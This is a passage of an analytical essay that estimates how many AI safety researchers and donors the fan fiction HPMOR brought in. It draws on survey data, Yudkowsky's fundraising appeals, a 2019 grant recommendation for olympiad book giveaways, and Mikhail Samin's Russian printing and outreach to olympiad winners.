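Many early readers, however, were too young to become researchers quickly. In LessWrong's 2012 survey of its users, those who had found the site through HPMOR were younger than the rest and more likely to be students. They were also less active, judging by the monthly votes on their posts and comments, though their IQ scores were about the same. An undergraduate in 2012 could well have been finishing a doctorate or starting a first research job when Open Philanthropy's advisers drew up their lists. Open Philanthropy's survey therefore probably missed the oldest readers the book brought into the field but included a fair number of the students.

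### How much they said it mattered

How a person first hears about AI risk may not matter much. Someone can read about it in a novel, forget it, and take up the subject years later because of a good supervisor. Open Philanthropy therefore also asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do in the world.

In one set of questions, respondents rated how much each of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places had helped or hindered. Rose gave 1 point for slight help, 3 for help and 10 for a lot of help, and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. Other measures counted how often respondents mentioned an influence in their own words, or named it among the most important. Rose recommended giving the four measures about equal weight, since none was clearly best.

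Yudkowsky's works did well on most of the measures. They were in a leading group of seven with 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, local and university groups, and the works of Bostrom and of Singer. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second group. This is good evidence that Yudkowsky's writing as a whole mattered to these people, perhaps as much as some organisations did, but it is poor evidence about HPMOR because his works also include the Sequences.

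No single influence received more than 10 per cent of the points. Respondents gave 867 unprompted answers about the factors that had mattered most in their lives, including supportive families and a naturally open mind. The Centre for Effective Altruism, CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute came third, fourth and fifth among the named people, organisations and works, although fewer than 16 respondents listed each one. Among the named influences, Rose estimated that books, blogs and other written works deserved about 15 per cent of the credit, conversations and other direct dealings with particular people about 30 per cent, and organisations about 40 per cent.

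Respondents were not very consistent. Of the 50 Rose looked at closely, about a fifth had listed one organisation, work or meeting place among the most important factors in their lives, then chose a different one as more important when shown the list of 34. Rose suspected that some people were reporting whether they liked something when asked whether it had helped them. If so, the survey would overstate the influence of a much-loved novel more than that of a useful but less enjoyable careers website.

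### Where the "five percent" comes from

The most widely available figure for the book's influence comes from the news site 404 Media. It reported in 2023 that a survey had found that, among people who had learned about effective altruism through books, "five percent" first encountered it through HPMOR. Most effective altruists had learned about the movement some other way, so the figure does not mean that one in twenty of them first encountered it through HPMOR.

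404 Media did not name the survey, but the 2020 EA Survey gives an idea of the scale. Of the 1,912 people who said where they had first heard of effective altruism, 9 per cent chose a book, article or blog post. If 5 per cent of those had meant HPMOR, the calculation would be:

0.05 × 0.09 × 1,912 ≈ 9 people

Nine people are about half of one per cent of everyone who answered.

That figure would be too low, however, because a count based only on the book category would miss some HPMOR readers. The 2020 survey had no separate box for HPMOR, and Rose noted that some people who mentioned the story in their written comments had ticked LessWrong, a natural choice for someone who finished the novel and went looking for more by the same author. Still, books, articles and blog posts together were the third most common answer, behind personal contact and 80,000 Hours, so LessWrong can't have had more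 than about 9 per cent. HPMOR's readers were only some of the people who chose it.

If the book's share among Open Philanthropy's respondents was "somewhat larger" than its share of the wider movement, that share probably amounted to closer to 20 people than 57, and may have been fewer than 20. This is an inference from rounded figures in two differently designed surveys, so it could easily be off by several people.

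404 Media also wrote that the Effective Altruism Forum has "hundreds of posts" by people describing how they found the movement through HPMOR. This is hard to reconcile with the small share of survey respondents reported in the same article, unless most of those people chose LessWrong in the survey or didn't take it. A search for the book's title would also find posts recommending, criticising or joking about it.

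### Whether the book's share has fallen

The EA Surveys suggest that fewer newcomers now arrive by this route. In the 2014 survey, 255 people, or 31 per cent, had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than twice as many as through friends. By 2020 the share was no more than about 9 per cent. The real fall was smaller, because the organisers of the early surveys had posted them on LessWrong and so reached a disproportionate number of its readers.

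But the change also appears when researchers compare people who joined at different times. According to *EA Survey 2022*, LessWrong and Alexander's blogs seem to have been less important in getting recent members involved than they were for earlier members. 80,000 Hours has been disproportionately important for people who joined since 2016. In the 2024 survey, the two largest sources of first contact were still personal contacts (18 per cent) and 80,000 Hours (16 per cent).

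None of these figures separates HPMOR from LessWrong, but the book's share has very probably fallen too. Its last chapter came out in 2015, so there were no new ones to generate excitement while the other routes grew. Because the movement as a whole has grown, the book may still be bringing in about as many readers a year as it used to.

Figures for effective altruism as a whole may also understate how much Yudkowsky's writing contributed to the part of the movement concerned with AI. In one of the earlier EA Surveys, 26 per cent of the people who favoured work on AI had first come to the movement through LessWrong, compared with 12 per cent of all respondents. Rose similarly found that LessWrong and HPMOR were more common starting points among people doing longtermist work than among effective altruists in general.

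### What researchers themselves say

The clearest named example is Sonia Joseph, from Huet's article, who read HPMOR at 14 and went on to Yudkowsky's other writing. The novel could make a fourteen-year-old want to read his essays, which then had to make the case about AI. Under Rose's method, such a person would still count as having arrived through HPMOR, because the tag records the first contact, not the text that changed her mind.

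Astral Codex Ten's writer was among those who doubted, while the story was running, that a Harry Potter novel was the best use of Yudkowsky's time, but later decided that the doubters had been completely wrong. The writer describes meeting unnamed "bright young MIT students" who work on AI safety and publicly attribute this to an adviser, but "in private they admit it was the fanfic".

If these students are typical, surveys and interviews understate the book's influence because some people are too embarrassed to mention it. The Open Philanthropy survey may have been less affected. The foundation knew who had given which answers, but many of its staff would not have laughed at respondents for naming the book. A researcher writing a biography for a university website has more reason to leave the book out.

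The anecdote is weak evidence of how many researchers the story brought in, though. The same passage claims that the story "basically one-shotted" (a gaming term for defeating an opponent with a single blow) a substantial percentage of the world's smartest science undergraduates, which is surely a joke, or at least an exaggeration. A well-known blogger in rationalist circles will also meet an unusual number of students who like rationalist fiction. MIT graduates did make up a surprisingly large part of Open Philanthropy's sample. About 7 per cent of respondents had been undergraduates there, roughly twice the rate for Oxford and Cambridge after adjusting for the size of the universities. But MIT attracts people who like computers, and that alone might explain the difference.

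People can also misremember in the other direction. Open Philanthropy asked respondents what age would have been best for them to hear about effective altruism, and on average they said 16. Rose cautioned that people may want to look like ideal effective altruists who were always open to the ideas, and that they may remember their younger selves as agreeing with their present opinions more than they did. A researcher who now thinks AI is the most important problem may likewise remember a beloved childhood book as a turning point, even if they saw it only as a good story at the time.

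### Who would have come anyway

Even if every respondent remembered perfectly, their answers would not show HPMOR's counterfactual effect, which is how many more researchers there are than if Yudkowsky had never written it. A teenager who enjoys a very long novel about cognitive biases might have found LessWrong anyway.

If a friend casually recommended HPMOR and the reader loved it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose tagged the reader as arriving through HPMOR rather than through the friend. In a footnote, Rose wondered whether that was right. The intuition seemed to be that anybody could have played the friend's part, while "HPMOR has to be HPMOR". But the survey was not otherwise meant to measure whether one influence could have replaced another, so Rose conceded that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent".

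The unease expressed in the footnote is justified. HPMOR is unique, but the reader didn't necessarily need it, because the same friend might have recommended the Sequences or *Superintelligence* a month later. Rose's rule therefore favours books over the people who recommend them. The rule could have made a noticeable difference, since about ten per cent of first contacts, or some 22 people, involved somebody else but didn't count as personal contact.

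Three quantities would settle the matter. Let n be the number of people who came in through the book, a the proportion of them who would have come anyway, and d the number whom the book put off but who would otherwise have joined. Then:

extra researchers = n(1 − a) − d

Surveys of how people got started are meant to measure n, but the result depends at least as much on the other two quantities, as some invented figures for 20 readers show.

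| Would have come anyway | Put off by the book | Extra researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 15 |
| 60% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 3 | −1 |

There is a little evidence that some people would have reached the field by another route. Thirteen of the 217 respondents, or 6 per cent, mentioned that they had discovered two parts of this world independently, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learned that the two were connected. Nobody had asked them about this, so Rose guessed that the real figure was much higher. The questionnaire also asked whether some other event would have had a similar effect on them, but Rose's published rankings reflect only how often people named an influence and how highly they rated it.

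HPMOR's effect on recruitment must also have changed over time. In 2010 a teenager had few ways to hear that AI might be dangerous. 80,000 Hours did not exist, Bostrom had not published *Superintelligence*, and newspapers rarely treated the subject as more than science fiction. A reader who found the issue through HPMOR that year might well have missed it otherwise. By 2015 there were several popular introductions, and since 2023 the subject has been in the news constantly. A reader who finds the issue through HPMOR today is more likely to be someone who would have heard the argument within months anyway.

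Finding the field early can matter even for people who would have found it eventually. Many respondents wished they had known about effective altruism before university, because it would have affected what they studied. HPMOR is one of the few works on Rose's list that a bookish fourteen-year-old might read for fun. If it led a future researcher to study computer science instead of law, it made a difference, even if they might otherwise have met the same ideas at a student society at twenty.

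The number of people put off, d, is even harder to estimate. Rose acknowledged that the survey consists mainly of success stories and provides little information about people who turned away, since someone wholly repelled would not have been on an adviser's list. Respondents tended to report more negative feelings about organisations and writings linked to the rationalists than about the rest, although some of the same items were also among the most helpful. If even people who had devoted their careers to the cause felt this way, some others who disliked the rationalists' style probably left before anybody could survey them.

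## Did the fan fiction bring in money, and who paid to give it away?

HPMOR has always been free, largely because J. K. Rowling owns the rights to Harry Potter. In his 2015 interview, Whelan suggested that Yudkowsky remove the Harry Potter elements and sell the result, as E. L. James had done with the *Twilight* fan fiction that became *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Yudkowsky refused because many scenes make sense only to readers who know Rowling's originals. As the story ended, Yudkowsky (2015) announced in *Author’s Note 119* that he would try to ask Rowling to allow a printed edition, with all profits going to a British charity. Rowling and her agents later turned down the Russian publisher Eksmo, which wanted to sell a translation. The book could therefore raise money for AI risk organisations only if its readers chose to donate.

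### What he asked readers for

In the summer of 2011, Yudkowsky offered to post chapters faster if readers donated to his employer, the Singularity Institute. Backers had agreed to double the first $125,000 given to its fundraiser, which had reached $39,000. He said he would post finished chapters every six days, or every five once the total reached $50,000, every four at $75,000 and every three if the fundraiser met its goal. According to interview notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), the institute was spending about $500,000 a year early that year, so the full $125,000, once doubled, would have covered about six months.

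By December 2012 Yudkowsky was asking readers to donate to CFAR instead. In a note on new chapters, he told HPMOR's readers that donations to CFAR would be matched dollar for dollar, up to $60,000, until the end of January. He also offered to work on the story full-time until he finished it if they gave CFAR a total of $1 million. He explained that CFAR did not pay him, and that the Singularity Institute, which did, had agreed to this offer because it thought CFAR's work important enough.

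Readers evidently did not give the million. In autumn 2013 Yudkowsky was still promising only to work on the story at least once a month, and in October he reported 739 words of the next instalment.

He asked readers to donate to both organisations that December, in HPMOR's *Author’s Note, Ch. 99-101*. The investor Peter Thiel had offered MIRI, as the institute was now called, $250,000 in matching funds, with a threefold match for new donors who gave a large amount. Yudkowsky gave the example of a new donor whose employer also matched donations. The donor's $2,500 would become $5,000, Thiel would add $15,000, and MIRI would receive $20,000. CFAR had a separate match of up to $150,000 from a group of supporters that included Liron Shapira, who later interviewed Holly Elmore about Yudkowsky.

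In the same note, Yudkowsky promoted the cause more directly. He told readers that to be a "PC", a player's character in a game rather than an extra, they had to involve themselves "in the Plot of the Story". He thought that plot, seen from a hundred million years in the future, was likely to concern the creation of artificial intelligence or an advance in human rationality. He added that "whoever actually shows up" gets the important things done.

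Some of the money he sought was for himself. In the late summer of 2013 he opened a T-shirt shop, which he described as his own and not MIRI's, and auctioned a day of his time. He promised to spend the proceeds on becoming more productive. The shirts couldn't carry the book's title or its hero's full name, because those were partly Rowling's.

Fanlore describes such appeals as "aggressive cross-marketing", and the notes support that description. The notes also show that the marketing was open, since Yudkowsky named the organisations, stated the sums and said which organisation paid his salary.

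### Whether anybody gave because of the book

The four matching offers in these notes total $585,000, but that figure does not measure what the book raised. The backers offered to match donations from anyone, including people who had never read HPMOR.

Donations for the institute's work and donations for faster HPMOR chapters could easily get mixed up, as an exchange on LessWrong during the 2011 fundraiser shows. The institute was asking for money to hire Luke Muehlhauser, its future executive director. When a supporter mentioned a cheque, Yudkowsky asked for the name so that he could work out how close HPMOR was to the four-day threshold. The fundraiser had presumably already passed $50,000, since he was no longer counting towards the five-day threshold. The cheque counted towards faster chapters even though it answered an appeal for Muehlhauser's salary.

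A comment on *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity* (2012), a LessWrong discussion, comes closer to showing the effect of an appeal. The commenter had set aside money to donate and had just read Yudkowsky's "(very convincing) request for CFAR donations". They had also heard a rumour that the Singularity Institute was steering donors to CFAR because CFAR needed the money more, and found this odd. The request may have been the one in HPMOR or another that Yudkowsky made at about the same time. The commenter was hesitating over a donation and did not report making one.

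James Miller, the economist who praised HPMOR as marketing, had given money to the institute. But he knew Yudkowsky and already agreed with him about AI, and he did not attribute his donations to the story. A LessWrong commenter guessed that HPMOR was the best publicity the institute had ever produced, and thought only a computer game could beat it.

The donor most likely to have been influenced by the book is Mikhail Samin, a Russian activist and entrepreneur who organised the largest printing of HPMOR. He reports on his LessWrong profile that a company he founded let him give more than $100,000 to effective altruist causes, including over $60,000 to MIRI. But he doesn't attribute the donations to the book, and a person with his interests could have found MIRI through LessWrong.

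No source shows that HPMOR caused a particular donation, but it probably caused some, because Yudkowsky put fundraising appeals in front of thousands of attentive readers for more than two years. MIRI or CFAR could have estimated the amount by asking new donors how they had heard of the organisation, or by comparing donations in the days after a new chapter with those on ordinary days.

The institute also paid Yudkowsky to work on HPMOR for a week in late 2012, allotted him more time in December 2013, and let him spend a month on the ending in 2014. His salary in early 2011 was about $80,000, according to the notes from Open Philanthropy, so at that rate the week and the month together cost a little over $8,000. An appeal could have covered that without persuading many readers to donate. In 2015 Yudkowsky described a harm that is harder to measure. He said his writing had "negative, as well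 as positive, consequences for public relations" and attracted sneering that harmed the projects people associated with him. He gave no example of a donor who had been put off.

### A good way to reach olympiad contestants

In the same farewell note, Yudkowsky gave a purpose for the book unrelated to donations. To explain why his plans are hard to summarise, he asked readers to imagine him trying to tell someone why a Harry Potter fan fiction would be "a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists" to work on making advanced AI safe. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for secondary school pupils, and MIRI's research was mostly mathematics. He also mentioned in the note that MIRI was looking for mathematicians.

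This sentence is the closest Yudkowsky comes to confirming 404 Media's description of the book as a recruiting tool. He mentions the plan alongside two years of blogging that he says he did to make a non-profit capable of mathematical research, which suggests that the recruitment was at least partly deliberate. It doesn't show what he intended in February 2010, since he was writing five years later, after the plan had worked. His early note about wanting to have fun writing again is better evidence of how the book began, but this sentence is evidence that he did at some point think of HPMOR as a means of recruitment.

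Other people took up the idea of reaching contestants by giving them the book. At least two groups tried it, both with Russian organisers, and critics have confused them with each other.

### The grant that the Fund did not pay

The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations for work on the far future. In spring 2019, its managers recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of HPMOR to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO in St Petersburg. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the Fund, had to approve each recommendation at the time.

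According to *April 2019* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund's own account of the round, a private donor chose to pay for the books before CEA had decided whether to approve the grant, so CEA neither approved nor refused it. The account doesn't name the donor. 404 Media wrongly reported in 2023 that the Fund had given the money.

Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, had already posted the recommendations on the Effective Altruism Forum, with the words "Total distributed: $923,150" below them. The post began with a warning that CEA still had to check them. The total on the Fund's later page is $875,150. The $48,000 difference is the $28,000 for HPMOR plus $20,000 for another recommendation that CEA did not approve. A journalist who read only the earlier post could have mistaken the HPMOR recommendation for a payment.

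Correcting the error is only a partial defense of the Fund. Its managers wanted to spend donors' money on the book and would have done so if someone else hadn't paid first. A critic who thinks the idea was foolish can still fault them for it.

### Habryka's case for the books

In his explanation of the grant, Habryka warned that other arguments for some of his recommendations would be easier to defend in public, but said he had tried to give the reasons that actually persuaded him. His reasoning about HPMOR depended mainly on how the book affects readers, whether these were the right readers, and whether Yagudin's team could carry out the project.

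He based his view of the book's effects on what he had observed in people and on his own opinions about how to teach rationality. He called HPMOR an engaging book that helps teach "scientific, practical and quantitative thinking". He thought giving such a book to young people was much more likely to help them make good decisions than to lead them into bad ones.

He also argued that mathematics olympiads select strongly for intelligence and more weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants are young enough to change direction, since many have yet to choose a university. He had visited SPARC, a summer programme on reasoning for mathematically gifted teenagers, and found its students generous and eager to improve the world. He recognised that pressuring minors was dangerous, and expected the olympiads' organisers to know how to protect them.

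Habryka had doubts about the team because he didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him. He called this the weakest link in his argument. But as he understood it, Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind a highly successful Russian printing of HPMOR, which reassured him. He also said the downside seemed limited.

Samin, who ran the Russian printing, later said the second half of this was false. He said he had not coordinated with anyone on the grant and was surprised to hear of it in 2019. If Samin is right, one of Habryka's two reasons for trusting an unfamiliar team was mistaken, and Habryka would have found this out by messaging him.

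### Was it worth $28,000?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Habryka had offered no evidence that buying copies of HPMOR was the most cost-effective way to interest mathematics contestants in the far future, though the critic did not claim that the books would have no effect. The critic argued that the reasoning should be especially strong when outsiders cannot inspect any evidence, and that the $28,000 spent on the books would be unavailable for anything else.

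Another commenter worried that the books would sit on shelves at home, and proposed making a podcast of the story that anyone could use indefinitely. Volunteers had recorded the whole book years before. The commenter was delighted to learn this and suggested telling the contestants about the recording.

Yagudin's group had asked about giving out books at competitions in other subjects as well as mathematics. Habryka replied that he thought mathematics contestants were the best choice, because SPARC and a similar European summer programme were available to any who were inspired by the book.

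Open Philanthropy's survey covered people whom its advisers valued at more than a $150,000 donation, which gives a rough idea of how well the books had to do. Suppose that one such person is worth exactly $150,000. The books would then be worth their price if they had this chance of bringing in one person who would not have come otherwise:

28,000 / 150,000 ≈ 19%

Habryka expected the book to go to everyone who qualified for the competitions, about 650 contestants, not only to medal winners. That is $43 per contestant, and a success rate of about one in 3,500 would be enough.

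That is a low bar, and it explains why a sensible person could support a grant that looks absurd. But it doesn't answer the critic, because almost anything given to these contestants might clear it, including a shorter, cheaper book that made the case about AI directly. The same round included $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student already researching how to stop AI systems from having large unintended effects. The critic wanted a comparison with uses of the money like that one, and Habryka did not make it.

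The plan also made it hard to find out who was right. The olympiads' organisers were to hand out the books, possibly with a leaflet from CFAR about effective altruism and rationality. Samin doubted that Yagudin's group could contact the recipients afterwards. An effect of one in 3,500 would be too small to detect among 650 people, but a group with their addresses could at least have asked whether they had read the book.

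Samin also argued that Yagudin's group should have returned most of the money because the 2020 IMO "was cancelled". In fact, the pandemic stopped contestants from travelling to St Petersburg, but the organisers held the competition remotely that September, with each country's team sitting the papers at home. vEnhance (2025), who marks IMO scripts, recalls in *IMO 2024 and 2025* doing so for "some virtual IMO during the pandemic". Samin still had a practical point, because the group could not hand out books in St Petersburg to teenagers in a hundred different countries and would have had to post them or change the plan. Neither the Fund nor Samin reports what happened to the books.

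### The Russian printing

The largest documented sum that people paid because of HPMOR went into printing it. On 17 July 2018 Samin, a former leader of the Russian branch of the parody Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, started a crowdfunding campaign for a three-volume edition of the Russian translation. About 200 people helped him. He asked for 1.086 million roubles, roughly $17,000, to print 1,000 copies, and raised it within 30 hours.

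By the end of September, 7,278 people had contributed 11.4 million roubles (about $175,000), an average of about $24 each. Samin printed 21,000 copies (63,000 volumes), and Yudkowsky wrote an introduction for them. On his profile, Samin calls the campaign the most heavily funded in Russian history. It held that record for one day, until a campaign to translate the board game *Gloomhaven* overtook it.

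This money did not support AI research. The campaign was non-commercial, and Samin had committed to spending at least as much on books and postage as he received. He has also said that no effective altruist money went into the printing. About 11,000 copies went to the people who had paid for them, and the campaign is good evidence that thousands of Russians wanted the story on paper. Samin was left with about 10,000 other copies, which he could not sell because of copyright.

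He gave many of the copies away. By January 2025 he had sent 2,126 to libraries across Russia that had requested them. When the crowdfunded money ran out, he and his colleagues spent about 2.2 million roubles of their own on postage and extra books. Delivery cost them about $5 a copy.

From December 2022 they offered the book to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry. Unlike the contestants in Yagudin's plan, these students had to ask for it, and some had already read it. Many also received Russell's *Human Compatible* or the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which is about threats to humanity's survival. Those two books do make an argument about AI. In the first few weeks, about 250 of the 400 winners who received HPMOR also requested Russell's book.

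### Fifteen hundred winners and nobody to write to them

By January 2025 Samin had contact details for 1,500 of these students and former students, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. He complained in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, that nobody was doing anything with them. The only follow-up had been an email about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, to some of those still at school. A couple of them had become fellows.

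Samin wanted a Russian speaker who understood the danger from AI to go through the medallists, send the promising ones a short summary and offer them a call. He thought this would be a better use of most such researchers' time than more technical research, because it might add very capable people to the field.

A forum user mistakenly thought the post described the result of the 2019 grant. The user complained that $28,000 had been spent on fan fiction that was free online and only loosely related to effective altruism, and that nobody had contacted the recipients afterwards. Samin then denied any connection with Yagudin's project. The confusion is understandable, since both men are called Mikhail and both set out to give the same book to olympiad contestants. Another user told the critic to take more care before attacking people.

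On LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the proposal "screams 'cult tactic'" and asked whether effective altruism was supposed to find valuable people and get them to help the movement. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably the most important problem humanity had ever faced, and to work on it if they judged that they should. That aim is neither secretive nor coercive, but he had also explained that he preferred giving copies to students over school libraries because "then we get to have their contact details". A student who asks for a free fantasy novel might reasonably feel misled on being offered a conversation about human extinction.

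Two former IMO medallists disagreed about the plan. One thought olympiad medallists were not an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving HPMOR to potential AI safety researchers. The other had got involved in AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier, and found the plan "extremely reasonable".

A participant who appears to have been Samin made a much stronger claim, that "approximately everyone" of Russian origin now working on AI safety had come to it because of HPMOR. He offered this as anecdote, citing a gold medallist in informatics who had contacted him days before and was working through a training course in AI safety. He also said that Russia's largest stockbroker had advertised the book as part of its New Year celebrations. If the claim were even half true, surveys that reach mostly English speakers would have missed a country where the book mattered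 far more than it did elsewhere. But someone who has distributed thousands of copies is much more likely to hear from readers who loved the book than from Russian researchers who came to the field another way.

Samin himself eventually followed up by buying 1,500 copies of the Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and emailing about 1,700 olympiad winners who had already received HPMOR. Within days he had posted 173 printed copies and sent 43 electronic ones, equal to about 13 per cent of the people he emailed. That is a respectable response to an unexpected email, and it shows that some of HPMOR's readers were willing to look at Yudkowsky's actual argument.

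### What the winners thought of it

Samin normally asks recipients to fill in a feedback form some time after the book arrives. On 1 May 2026 he announced results in a LessWrong post, *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?*. More than half of respondents rated the book 10 out of 10. He had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, make a page presenting his data, and he warned that the page might contain mistakes about things other than the data.

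The announcement gives neither the number of replies nor the response rate, so it is hard to know what the score represents. Suppose 170 of 1,700 recipients replied and 90 of them gave the book full marks. More than half of the replies would be perfect scores, but they would come from only about 5 per cent of recipients. The other 95 per cent would include many who liked the book less and many who never opened it.

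The sample would lean towards admirers even if everybody had replied, because they had all requested a very long Harry Potter story, some of them after reading it online. A prospective donor can therefore learn little from the score about what would happen if Yagudin gave the book to 650 contestants who had not asked for it, as he planned to.

The announcement also does not report whether any of the winners went on to study or work in AI safety, which is what Habryka and his critic disagreed about. Samin has acknowledged elsewhere that the long-term effect is "somewhat tricky to measure", though he considers the project an obviously good use of resources. He could start by asking the people on his mailing list what they do now. In May 2026 he still had 5,500 copies and was still asking LessWrong's readers what to do with them and with "these very capable people who've read HPMOR".
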